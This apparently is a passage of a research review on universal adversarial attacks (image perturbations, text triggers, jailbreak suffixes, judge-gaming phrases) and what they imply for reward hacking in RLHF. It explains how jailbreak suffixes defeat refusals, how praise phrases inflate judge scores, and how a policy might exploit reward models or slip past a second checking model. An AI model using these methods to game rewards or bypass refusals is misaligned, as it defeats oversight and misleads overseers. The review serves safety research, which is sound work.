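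A broader comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025), gives mixed results for eight image models, seven of which had learned from unlabelled images. The most robust model, MoCoV3, lost 54% of its accuracy to per-image attacks and 38% to universal ones. MoCoV1, an older model in the same family, lost 77% to universal attacks and 71% over all attacks together, so the per-image attacks did less damage. These averages cover several types of attack, and a thorough per-image search can't do worse than a universal perturbation at the same budget, so the MoCoV1 result probably reflects the strength of the particular attacks used.

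A fooling rate can't exceed 100%, so it doesn't show what a per-image attacker could do with its forty-fold surplus in length. If a policy uses one exploit for every prompt instead of a separate one for each, the reward determines whether it loses a little, like the gap in fooling rates, or a lot, like the gap in length. A yes-or-no judge gives a reward of at most 1, so separate exploits can gain only on the questions that a stock phrase doesn't already win. A reward model's open-ended score keeps rising as exploits fit better, so the loss there could be very large.

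### Whether universal perturbations differ in kind

Park and colleagues argue that universal perturbations differ in kind from per-image ones and are not just weaker versions of them. They used projected gradient descent to find both and varied only the number of images that had to share a perturbation. Each attack targeted one of ten classes, such as bird or truck.

Under magnification, per-image perturbations still look like noise, but universal ones contained bird heads and outlines of cars and mushrooms, matching their target class. When the researchers cut random square patches out of a universal perturbation and tested each one alone, the patches that worked best were also the easiest to recognize as the target class.

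Universal perturbations also kept working better when they were moved. After a shift of more than eight pixels, a per-image perturbation did no better than chance, while a universal one still worked on a fair share of images. Park and colleagues explain this by symmetry. A shifted photograph is still an ordinary photograph, so a universal perturbation works on it too. Shifting the photograph under a fixed perturbation is equivalent to shifting the perturbation the other way, and the classifier treats both much alike, so the shifted perturbation should also work. The argument extends to any alteration that turns ordinary inputs into other ordinary inputs. It suggests that researchers could test a suspected exploit in a policy by rewording the prompt, changing the names in it, and checking whether the exploit still earns its reward. An exploit shared across prompts should still earn it, while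 one that fits a single prompt may not.

The third difference is in what the perturbations contain. Earlier research had found that per-image attacks exploit "non-robust features", patterns that do predict a class but that a tiny change can reverse. To measure how far universal perturbations use such patterns, Park and colleagues chose a random new class for each training image, added a perturbation that made an existing classifier predict that class, and changed the label to match. Nearly all the labels now looked wrong to a person. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Only the perturbations linked the training images to their new labels, so anything the new classifier learned had to come from them.

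With per-image perturbations, the new classifier got 74.5% of the ordinary photographs right. With universal ones it got 23.2%, where guessing would give 10%. The difference was similar under a limit on pixel changes (78.7% against 26.5%) and on CIFAR-10, a set of smaller images (64.3% against 23.3%). Universal perturbations fail on some images, so the researchers kept only the successes and cut the per-image set to the same size. The small signal that remains in the universal perturbations is probably real, because the classifier still scored 19.1% in a version where any visible resemblance to a class pointed to the wrong label.

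They also varied K, the number of images that shared one perturbation:

| K | Accuracy of a classifier trained on the perturbations | Accuracy above the 10% from guessing, as a share of the figure for K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (per-image attack) | 74.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 57.1% | 73% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 80% |
| 8 | 57.4% | 73% |
| 16 | 34.3% | 38% |
| 32 | 21.8% | 18% |
| 256 | 19.1% | 14% |

About a quarter of the signal is lost when two images share a perturbation, and most of it is lost by K = 16. The resemblance to the target class becomes obvious only at about K = 64, after most of the signal is lost. The rise from 57.1% to 61.3% is a reason not to read too much into differences of a few points.

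The need to suit several images at once seems to change which patterns a perturbation uses. Park and colleagues trained a classifier on per-image perturbations of half the usual length, and it scored 76.6%, compared with 57.1% when two images shared a full-length perturbation. Splitting a fixed budget between the images therefore doesn't explain the loss by itself. Making the images more alike hardly helped. When all the images that shared a perturbation came from a single class, accuracy was 23.9%, and when they came from a single subclass, such as one type of dog, it was 27.1%.

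If these image results carry over to reward models, a per-input exploit would combine many weak features that correlate with good answers in the preference data, while a shared exploit would rely on a few cues less closely tied to quality. The results also suggest that limiting a policy to one kind of task, such as programming, would not make its exploits much more like a per-input attacker's. Both predictions assume that the policy reuses one exploit exactly, as the images in these experiments shared a single perturbation, but a policy can adapt its exploit to the prompt.

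### Transfer between models

Park and colleagues also reported that universal perturbations transfer to other classifiers less well than per-image ones. They made both kinds on one ResNet-18, kept those that worked, and tested them on a VGG16 and on a second ResNet-18 with a different random initialization. The per-image perturbations produced the intended label more often for all ten classes.

This does not contradict the 2016 result, because universal perturbations can transfer much better than random noise and still transfer worse than per-image ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because those made for one classifier fooled the others on 39% to 74% of images. But they counted any change of label as a success, while in Park and colleagues' test the second classifier had to give the exact label that the attacker wanted. The 2016 paper also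 has no per-image attack to compare with.

A policy's exploits could then be fairly specific to the reward model it trained against. That would be consistent with "Thought process:", which got a favorable verdict from one judge on most questions and from another on almost none. If this holds generally, a second reward model not used in training would be a useful check on a policy, and more useful than per-input attacks would suggest.

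Transfer improves a great deal, however, if the search uses many models. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP encoders, networks that turn images and captions into comparable lists of numbers and that many vision-language models use to process images. They drew on a pool of up to 64 encoders, and at each step the search mostly picked those that the current perturbation fooled least. They then added the finished perturbation, with a maximum pixel change of 12, to images from eight collections and tested it on nine encoders outside the pool. These nine lost on average 48.4% of their classification accuracy when the search used one encoder, 69.2% with a pool of 16, and 75.6% with a pool of 64.

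The X-Transfer results suggest a problem with a common defence, which is to train a policy against several reward models at once so that a flaw in any one of them matters less. This training also searches for exploits that work on all the models, and the results suggest that such exploits are more common than one might hope and carry over to models outside the group. An independent reward model would then be a weaker check on a policy trained against many reward models than on a policy trained against one.

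### Recent attacks on vision-language models

More recent experiments have moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and Claude, commercial models that newer versions have since replaced. The attacker picks a target picture, say of a cat, and looks for a perturbation that makes the model describe a different photograph as if it showed the target. Lu and colleagues couldn't see inside the commercial models, so they searched for perturbations on public image encoders and relied on those perturbations also working on the commercial models.

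For each of 100 targets, the search used 20 photographs and the test used 30 others. The table gives success rates for the universal perturbation and for the strongest per-image method tested.

| Model | Per-image search on the photograph itself | Universal, photographs used in its search | Universal, new photographs | Per-image perturbation reused on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 85.5% | 61.7% | 3.3% |
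| Gemini-2.0 | 85.4% | 75.5% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| Claude | 18.0% | 25.0% | 15.9% | 2.6% |

The right-hand column confirms the 2016 finding that per-image attacks rarely carry over to other images. A universal attacker gives up the difference between running a fresh search on each photograph and using the universal perturbation on new photographs, which is 31 points on GPT-4o, 29 on Gemini-2.0 and 2 on Claude. This comparison is closer to like-for-like than any in the earlier work because the targets, models and scoring are the same, although the two figures compared for each model come from different photographs in the same collection.

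The universal perturbation worked better on Claude than the per-image search did, on the photographs both had used. Perfect searches wouldn't produce this result, but neither search could optimize against Claude itself. A perturbation that has to work on twenty photographs may depend less on the peculiarities of the public encoders. A policy can optimize against its own reward model, because it trains on that model's scores.

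Lu and colleagues also varied the number of photographs in the search, much as Park and colleagues varied K. On GPT-4o, a perturbation made from two photographs succeeded on 95.0% of those photographs and 9.0% of new ones. The rates were 98.0% and 27.0% with five photographs, 87.0% and 42.3% with ten, and 85.5% and 61.7% with twenty. Using more photographs made the perturbation slightly worse on the ones in the search and far better on new ones. A policy trained on a handful of prompts could therefore learn exploits that fail on other prompts, while training on thousands should push a policy towards exploits that generalize. Researchers could check this by training policies on prompt sets of different sizes and comparing their rewards on new prompts.

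An attack can also have a high success rate when the attacker has little control over the answers. Universal attacks on vision-language models commonly report success rates of 60% to 80%, but these figures can fail to separate answers that merely changed from answers that said what the attacker wanted (Liu and Lao, 2026). In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao optimized one image to make several open models say a chosen phrase, whatever the user asked. A ready-made network then turned that image into a faint perturbation for ordinary photographs, with a maximum pixel change of 16. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, each with and without the perturbation, and an automatic text comparison found that 66.4% had changed. Only 50 answers, or 0.756%, contained any trace of the attacker's message, and two contained it more or less word for word.

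The 0.756% probably understates what universal attacks can do, because Liu and Lao found that the network in the middle of their pipeline erased part of the message. Their attack also didn't change any of 2,205 answers from the model BLIP-2, and they consider this unexplained. Huang and colleagues reduced the quality of BLIP-2's captions by up to 64.1% with a smaller perturbation, so the model isn't immune to universal attacks.

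Any change of label counts as fooling a classifier, but a policy gains only from changes that raise its reward. A fooling rate of 80% therefore doesn't mean that a fixed exploit would raise the reward on 80% of prompts. However, a reward model outputs a single number, and raising it is much easier than making a model write a particular web address. The policy's task is probably harder than changing a label and easier than producing a chosen phrase.

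### Would shared exploits be easier to recognize?

Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations resemble their target class. This gives some hope that, in RLHF, people may be able to see why a reward model scores an exploit highly if the exploit has to work on every prompt. Such an exploit can't depend on the details of any one prompt, so it has to use something the reward model responds to nearly everywhere. That is likely to be a cue that matters across the preference data, such as a confident opening or a polite tone. A per-input exploit could instead combine many faint cues in a way that nobody can interpret.

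Some known exploits fit this pattern. "Thought process:" looks like the start of a carefully reasoned answer, much as the magnified perturbations looked like rough sketches of birds. The apologies that one reward model scored highly are easy to understand, since a courteous response is often a good one. The gibberish from the policy of Zhang, Huo and colleagues fits badly, since "BrowserAnimationModule" doesn't resemble any part of a good story. That policy was trained without a KL penalty, which would have favored exploits made of ordinary language. But then the penalty might be what makes exploits recognizable, whether or not they are shared.

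The perturbations of Huang and colleagues contain patterns that people can easily see, many of them like buildings mixed with scraps of nonsense text. The patterns became clearer as the pool of encoders grew and the attack became more successful, which supports the prediction. But the encoders matched these patterns to unrelated ideas, including cheese, so people who saw a pattern would still have been wrong about what it meant to the model. These perturbations had no target class, while Park and colleagues studied only perturbations that had one. An attack on a reward model has a definite target, a high score, so Park and colleagues' case is probably the closer of the two.

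Huang and colleagues also found that the patterns reflected the encoders' training data. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced perturbations that looked like such images. By analogy, a reward model's preference data might be a good place to look for the origin of a strange exploit, even when the text doesn't show why the exploit scores well.

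## Do universal text triggers and jailbreak suffixes carry over to new prompts and new models?

Attacks on language models are closer to reward hacking than image perturbations are, because the attacker has to choose whole tokens, as a policy does, instead of slightly adjusting every pixel. Researchers use "transfer" for two properties of these attacks. Transfer across inputs means an attack found on some inputs also works on others against the same model. Transfer across models means an attack found on one model also works on another.

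During an ordinary training run, one reward model scores the policy. An exploit learned on one batch of prompts keeps earning reward on later batches only if it also works on new prompts. The score another reward model would give does not affect the policy's weights. Transfer across models matters when developers replace the reward model, combine several, or use a second one to check the finished policy.

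### One trigger for a whole dataset

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted universal perturbations from images to text. A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that causes a chosen prediction when an attacker attaches it to any input from a dataset. The search solves this problem:

minimize over triggers t: average over inputs x of [ loss of the chosen prediction on t followed by x ]

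This objective has the same form as the universal value defined earlier, except that it minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a reward. The search starts from a filler word, uses gradients averaged over a batch of inputs to estimate which token swaps would help, and keeps the swaps that do. It rejects a token that helps on one input but hurts on the rest of the batch. The researchers ran the search on one set of examples and measured success on another, so all their success rates already include transfer across inputs.

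A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative had 86.2% accuracy on positive reviews. Adding one word cut that to 46%, three words to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%.

The experiment most like an attack on a reward model used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The attacker could add one word to the front of the hypothesis but couldn't change the premise, much as a policy writes the response but not the prompt. Wallace and colleagues report that accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack for all three labels, averaged over the five best words for each label. The search for those words used only two of the three classifiers.

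| Correct label | ESIM (used in the search) | DA (used in the search) | DA-ELMo (not used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.1% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

The right-hand column is evidence of transfer across models, but the two models are similar. DA-ELMo has the same design as DA and differs in how it represents words.

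A second experiment used SQuAD, a reading test in which a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. For each type of question, the researchers chose an answer in advance, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for words to put around it. They added the same text to the front of every paragraph and counted a success only if the model gave exactly the chosen answer. The table shows success rates when the search used one model and when it used two copies of that model trained from different random starting points. The figures for other models are averages over three models.

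| Question type | One-model search, same model | One-model search, other models | Two-copy search, same model | Two-copy search, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 28.2% | 31.6% | 28.2% |
| Who | 48.3% | 13.8% | 34.4% | 23.2% |
| When | 44.0% | 23.4% | 39.4% | 22.8% |
| Where | 46.7% | 8.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |

The triggers transfer fairly well across inputs here but much less well across models, except on "why" questions. Using two copies of the model in the search made the "who" and "where" triggers work better on the other models but somewhat worse on the original.

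In this experiment's best-known result, a trigger made a model give one fixed, violent answer to 72% of "why" questions. The researchers had searched for the trigger on a different model, where it worked on 31.6% of questions. When they moved it to a model with other word representations, it worked on 49.7%. They then queried the new model to find which of the trigger's words to delete, and the shortened trigger worked on 72.9%. The 72% figure therefore reflects both transfer across models and some fitting to the new model.

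### What triggers reveal about the data and the model

Wallace and colleagues argue that a universal trigger is a good tool for analysis because it can't depend on the details of any one input. If it works, it must exploit a general pattern in the model's behavior, often one learned from a flaw in its training data.

The evidence is strongest for SNLI, where some words in the hypothesis go with particular labels whatever the premise is. The researchers ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. The trigger words ranked near the top for the labels they cause, and "nobody", which made a classifier call 99.43% of entailment pairs contradictions, ranked first. The researchers then skipped the search and added the words most associated with contradiction. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" cut accuracy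 on entailment pairs to between 1% and 4%. Someone with the training data and no access to the classifier could have found these exploits by counting words. The same might be true of reward models, since a phrase that appears much more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones is an obvious candidate for a stock opener.

On SQuAD, the models relied on the type of answer. When the researchers cut every question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who?", "when?" and "where?" questions and 96% of "why?" questions. The model evidently chose text that resembled a person, a date or a place in the right surroundings. The triggers also worked with other answers in the same surroundings. With a different name, the "who" trigger succeeded on 40.8% of questions instead of 48.3%, and with a different phrase, the "why" trigger's success rate rose from 31.6% to 44.5%.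 Word counts didn't explain the triggers' success, because triggers made from the words that usually surround an answer did only slightly better than adding the chosen answer on its own.

The reusable part of the SQuAD trigger is a frame that an attacker can fill with different content, so a universal exploit need not be a fixed string. A policy could learn such a frame and fill it with something suited to each prompt.

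The bottom row of the SNLI table is a more serious problem for the claim that universal attacks are a good guide to what a policy will exploit. No single word did much to make the classifiers predict "entailment" for contradiction pairs. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many words from the premise. A fixed trigger can't exploit this because its words don't change with the premise. An attacker who reads each premise could copy words from it, and so could a policy that reads each prompt. The experiment didn't test that attack, so the size of the effect is unknown. But if the suspicion is right, a search for universal triggers would miss a weakness that applies to nearly every input.

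### A geometric explanation

Triggers also work on models that write text. With a six-token trigger in front, a version of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) with 117 million weights wrote an explicitly racist statement in 63 of 100 samples. With the same trigger, a version with 345 million weights did so 58% of the time. Most of the trigger is nonsense. Its one meaningful word, the name of a racial group, produced explicit racism in only 2% of samples on its own.

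Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, offer an explanation for why nonsense text can have such a specific effect. Language models represent text as vectors, and texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that are close together. The researchers conjecture that a trigger acts like a single vector in the region that holds the text it was designed to produce. On this view, the search for a trigger can succeed with any string that lands in that region, whether or not a person could read it.

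To test this, they collected ten groups of sentences and averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors over each sentence. They then compressed these vectors with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together. The trigger and three variants of it landed close to racist text, whether or not that text had been used in the original search, and further from sentences about climate change and positive sentences about racial groups. The pattern held when the compressed vectors had as many as 250 dimensions, and for several distance measures.

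Two other triggers, one meant to produce text against vaccination and the other text in support of a flat Earth, gave less clear results. Both were close to sentences on either side of their topic, and the model sometimes wrote in favour of vaccination or against the flat Earth. These triggers seem to have captured the topic but not the opinion. The evidence is also limited, since it comes from three triggers and one small model. ChatGPT wrote the positive and neutral sentences, so some of their distance from the racist text could reflect style rather than meaning.

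If the explanation is right, it weakens the argument that a policy can't find what a gradient search finds because it would never sample such unlikely strings. If the effect depends on the region where a string lands, many other strings should land there too, and some of them may be ordinary sentences. Consistent with this, Wallace and colleagues found that restarting their search gave different triggers that worked about equally well. A policy could then exploit the same flaw as the gradient search without writing the same text.

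### Jailbreak suffixes

A jailbreak is text that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method looks for a single nonsensical suffix that works when added to many harmful requests, and it can search against several open models at once.

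"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (Zou et al., 2023) reports attacks that elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours in a benchmark from Vicuna, an open model to which the researchers had full access. They also tried suffixes on commercial models whose weights they couldn't see, and these succeeded on up to 84% of requests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. The 84% was the best result, not a typical one, and all of these models are now old. The transfer to commercial models attracted most of the attention because it suggested that anyone with a small open model could attack a large closed one.

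Jailbreak suffixes are useful evidence here because they show whether a network trained on human judgements has weaknesses that one fixed text can trigger on nearly any input, and whether another network has the same ones. But they are designed to overcome refusals rather than raise a score, and they go into the prompt, which a policy doesn't control.

### New requests, same model

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer to new prompts and new models, using 13 open models. Despite the title, they found strong transfer to new prompts. They used Zou and colleagues' search method to find suffixes on 25 harmful requests, then tested the suffixes on 25 new requests from the same collection and 418 from four others, which included hate speech and controversial topics. They measured how much adding a suffix increased the share of harmful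 responses, which avoids crediting the suffix for requests the model would have answered anyway.

Meade and colleagues highlight four models that had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating example answers. On all four, the suffixes worked better on the 25 new requests than on the 25 used in the search. They worked almost as well on three of the other collections, and less well on the fourth. Most suffixes that succeeded on one of these models also worked on subjects not covered in the search. The researchers point out that the requests were all of similar length, so the suffixes might do worse on longer ones.

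This transfer is much better than what Lu and colleagues got with images, where universal perturbations worked clearly less often on new photographs. One likely reason is that harmful requests on any subject all meet the same obstacle, the model's tendency to refuse, so an attack that removes it for one request removes it for all of them. Reward models may have weaknesses like this (giving high scores to apologies may be one), but a reward model that uses different features to score code, poems and medical advice might not.

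In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied why some suffixes carry over and others don't. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran 100 searches from different random starting points, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They then tried every suffix on every other request. Each search targeted a single request, so the experiment shows how often a suffix found for one request happens to be universal.

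Transfer was common on Qwen-2.5-3B but rare on Llama-3.2-1B. In a smaller test on the Llama model, about 1.4% of 40,000 combinations of suffix and request succeeded. Some suffixes failed on the request they came from but worked on others.

In tests by Ball and colleagues, whether a suffix worked on a new request depended mostly on the particular request and suffix, and hardly at all on how similar the new request was to the original one. Similarity alone accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. When they also accounted for how easy each request was to attack and how strong each suffix was, the figure rose to between 61% and 79%.

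This supports the claim that a universal attack is a good guide. If a strong suffix is strong nearly everywhere, a policy that tailored its exploit to each prompt's subject would gain little over one that always used the best exploit. It also suggests that exploits learned on one subject will show up on unrelated ones. But an attack can fit an input in ways other than subject. For example, the SNLI classifiers seem to have a weakness for repeated words that doesn't depend on subject, but exploiting it still requires reading the input.

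### The direction that a good suffix changes

Ball and colleagues traced the strength of a suffix to one direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes while reading the text. Earlier research had found this "refusal direction" v by taking the average activations on harmful requests and subtracting the average on harmless ones. Adding v makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. The researchers defined the push of a suffix as how far it moves the activations away from refusal:

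push = (activations on the request) · v − (activations on the request with the suffix) · v

They fitted a statistical model that included the push, the strength of the request's own refusal signal and the size of the shift at right angles to v. With the other features at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2, 21 on Qwen, 32 on Vicuna and 37 on Llama 2. A larger shift at right angles to v raised the odds on two models and lowered them on the other two. Interactions between the features were small compared with their separate effects.

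The push corresponds to progress along the shared part s in the earlier vector example, and these results suggest that the shared part is large for refusals. Reward models could well have a similar structure, since many of them compute the score by applying one linear function to the activations at the last token of the response, so a single direction determines the score. We don't know whether one text can move the activations along that direction for every prompt.

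These are correlations, and the researchers' interventions had modest effects. When they changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but it fell below 1.4% when they favoured push more heavily. Rewording requests to weaken the refusal signal made attacks easier, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. The push probably causes some of the transfer, but other factors must matter too.

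Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, may have found part of the reason some suffixes work on many more unseen requests than others, which they also observed. They traced the effect to the flow of information from the suffix to the fixed formatting tokens just before the model's reply. Suffixes that dominated this flow more strongly worked on more requests. Using this finding, they made suffixes up to five times as universal without extra computation. They also built a countermeasure that at least halved the attack's success rate with little loss of the model's usefulness.

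Subhash and colleagues had looked for a similar effect and found no conclusive evidence that trigger tokens attract a disproportionate share of attention. But they studied a small sentiment classifier, which doesn't generate replies and has no formatting tokens of this kind. Reward models that take the score from the last token may have a comparable bottleneck. If so, the end of a response would be the likely place for a universal exploit. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

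### Models that resisted a direct search

Six of the 13 models that Meade and colleagues studied were trained with preference optimization, meaning RLHF or a method that trains directly on preference data. Suffixes rarely worked on these six, even when the search had full access to the model under attack. On Llama2-13B-Chat, three suffixes raised the share of harmful responses by an average of 4 percentage points. The researchers also ran the search on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 together, and two of the three suffixes it found produced no harmful responses from either model.

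Models trained only to imitate examples were much easier to attack than preference-optimized ones, although some looked just as safe in normal use. One model, trained to imitate the answers of Llama2-7B-Chat, gave harmful responses to an average of 0.2% of requests across five collections, compared with 0% for the original and 1% for Starling-7B-β, another preference-optimized model. A search for suffixes quickly succeeded on the imitation but mostly failed on the original. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically on ordinary inputs but differ greatly in how easily an attacker can exploit them. Similarly, a reward model's good agreement with human preferences on a test set is weak evidence that it resists exploits.

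A reward model doesn't clearly belong with either group. It learns from human preferences, like the six resistant models, but it does so through ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of comparisons, which is more like the fine-tuned models. RLHF penalizes a policy for bad responses it wrote itself, and a reward model doesn't usually get that kind of correction. I would not take Llama 2's resistance as evidence that reward models are hard to attack with fixed text.

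The resistance may also be partly due to limited searching. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours and made three suffixes for each set of models, and they stress that they don't claim that no working suffixes exist. Ball and colleagues made 10,000 suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the resistant models, and some carried over to other requests, though mostly to a few vulnerable ones. A training run is more like the larger experiment, because the policy writes many thousands of responses and training can start reinforcing an exploit after one success.

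### New models

To test transfer across models, Meade and colleagues repeated the searches that Zou and colleagues had run on three sets of open models, then tried the resulting suffixes on 13 models. Some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, neither of which had gone through preference optimization. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the average increase in harmful responses was zero. Searching on preference-optimized models didn't improve transfer, and suffixes made for the 7B version of Llama 2 failed on the 13B version and vice versa.

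This doesn't contradict the original results, which Meade and colleagues partly reproduced. They confirmed transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also used stricter methods, with more varied requests and a classifier trained to detect harmful content, whereas the earlier method only searched responses for certain strings. They claim that the suffix search doesn't reliably find suffixes that work on most other models.

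Zou and colleagues suggested that their attacks may have worked on the GPT models because Vicuna, one of the models they searched on, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and so may share its weaknesses. Reward models also often share training data, or learn from labels produced by the same judge. If this explanation is right, a policy's exploits would carry over easily between such reward models.

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder target, worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. Perhaps a harder target forces the search to find more general attacks. A simpler explanation is that Qwen is easy to jailbreak, so almost any suffix has a fair chance of working. Either way, a reward model weaker than the one used in training would be a poor check on the policy, because exploits that work on the stronger model may also work on the weaker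 one, and a stronger reward model would be a better check.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a more general account of when attacks should carry over to another model. They distinguish attacks on the input, such as added text, from attacks on a network's internal representation of the input. Suppose a network computes its output as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is a fixed vector. A second network computes exactly the same outputs, but with its representations rotated and w rotated to match. Any change to x has the same effect on both networks, so attacks on the input transfer perfectly. An attack that adds a vector δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. If δ is the best attack on the first network and Q is random, the typical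 size of the second effect relative to the first is about

√(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. For H = 4,096 that is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Experiments by Gupta and colleagues mostly support this. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Universal perturbations of the images transferred between classifiers, while perturbations of the internal layers mostly did not. Attacks on the internal representations of language models also mostly failed to transfer. The researchers propose that image attacks on vision-language models also count as attacks on the representation, since the image enters the language model as a set of vectors, and that this is why two earlier studies couldn't get such attacks to transfer. The divide isn't absolute, because Lu and colleagues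 did transfer image attacks to GPT-4o and Gemini, but the theory allows for transfer when the models' representations are similar enough.

A policy produces text, so its exploits are attacks on the input, the kind that can transfer between models. How well they transfer depends on how similarly two reward models score responses, including strange ones that neither saw in training. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues searched for text suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Suffixes seemed to work better on models built on the same underlying language model, while sharing the component that processes images made little or no difference. A second reward model is therefore probably a better check on a policy if it is built on a different base model.

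Even then, checking a policy with one independent reward model may not be enough. In this experiment, the same suffix could succeed on every request with one of the 14 models and on none with another. If exploits of reward models vary as much, a policy may pass that check while still using an exploit that a third reward model would also reward.

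## Can one fixed answer win a high score from a reward model on every prompt?

It is simpler to first ask whether a single text scores well on every prompt, whoever finds it, before asking what a policy would learn. The text could be a complete fixed answer or a phrase added to the end of an ordinary answer. Either succeeds if it outscores ordinary answers on most prompts.

Much of the evidence comes from attacks on LLM judges, and fewer experiments have tested reward models directly. Developers now use LLM judges in reinforcement learning as well as in benchmarks (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*).

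### One phrase added to any text

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that raises a judge's score when added to the end of any text. Their judge was FlanT5-xl, a language model with 3 billion weights, which rated machine-written summaries and conversational replies from 1 to 5. To get the score, they averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it.

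The search built the phrase one word at a time. At each step it tried every word in an English word list and kept the one that most raised the average score over a small set of texts (40 summaries or 24 replies). Raina and colleagues then tested the finished phrases on articles and conversations that the search had not used. Four words raised the average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for replies. Each article had 16 competing summaries, and the one with the phrase attached almost always came first, with an average rank of 1.03. The phrases were mostly words of praise, such as "outstandingly", so the judge may have treated praise inside the text as evidence of its quality.

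The same judge was much harder to fool when it had to choose the better of two texts. Raina and colleagues ran a new search for this setting and showed the judge each pair in both orders. A useless phrase would leave the attacked text winning 50% of the time, and the best phrases raised this to between 51% and 57%.

One possible reason is that the phrase has to make the judge more likely to answer "A" when the attacked text comes first and less likely when it comes second. Raina and colleagues tested this by always putting the attacked text in the same position, which should have made the attack much easier if this explanation were right. It helped only slightly, if at all, so the reason for the difference is still unclear.

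A reward model is on the weaker side of this divide. It usually learns from comparisons, but once trained it scores each response alone. If a phrase adds two points to nearly every response, a policy can gain two points on nearly every prompt by using it.

Raina and colleagues also tested the phrases on larger judges that they had not used in the search. The table gives average scores before and after adding the four-word phrase.

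| Judge | Summaries, overall quality | Replies, overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (used in the search) | 3.73 → 4.74 | 2.93 → 4.63 |
| Llama2-7B | 3.74 → 4.44 | 2.32 → 3.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.92 → 1.83 | 1.57 → 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 → 3.52 | 2.57 → 2.36 |

The phrases worked on Llama 2 but not on the other two. Shorter phrases sometimes transferred better. The first three words of the phrase for replies raised GPT-3.5's score from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth word removed the gain, perhaps because longer phrases fit the peculiarities of the small judge. Results also depended on what the judge was rating. When Mistral rated how well a reply continued the conversation, a different phrase raised the score from 2.01 to 3.27. Most of these results are much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that transferred phrases can produce maximum scores whatever the text.

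These judges were general language models following a written instruction to grade. In one test, Raina and colleagues attacked UniEval, a scorer more like a reward model, which its developers had fine-tuned to rate summaries. They searched for phrases directly against UniEval, but the four-word phrase for overall quality lowered the average score from 0.80 to 0.73. The phrase for coherence did even worse, and only fluency rose a little, from 0.74 to 0.77. This is mildly encouraging for reward models, but a search that lowers the score has probably just failed, and a stronger one might succeed.

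### Every one-token answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided the problem of weak searches by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They did this for ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion weights. They scored about 128,000 responses for some models and 256,000 for others, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code.

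In every model, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. In a model with 2 billion weights built on Google's Gemma 2, "LOVE" scored highest, at 4.56. The top tokens also included "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. In a model with 3 billion weights from the same developer, "freedom" scored highest, at 3.36.

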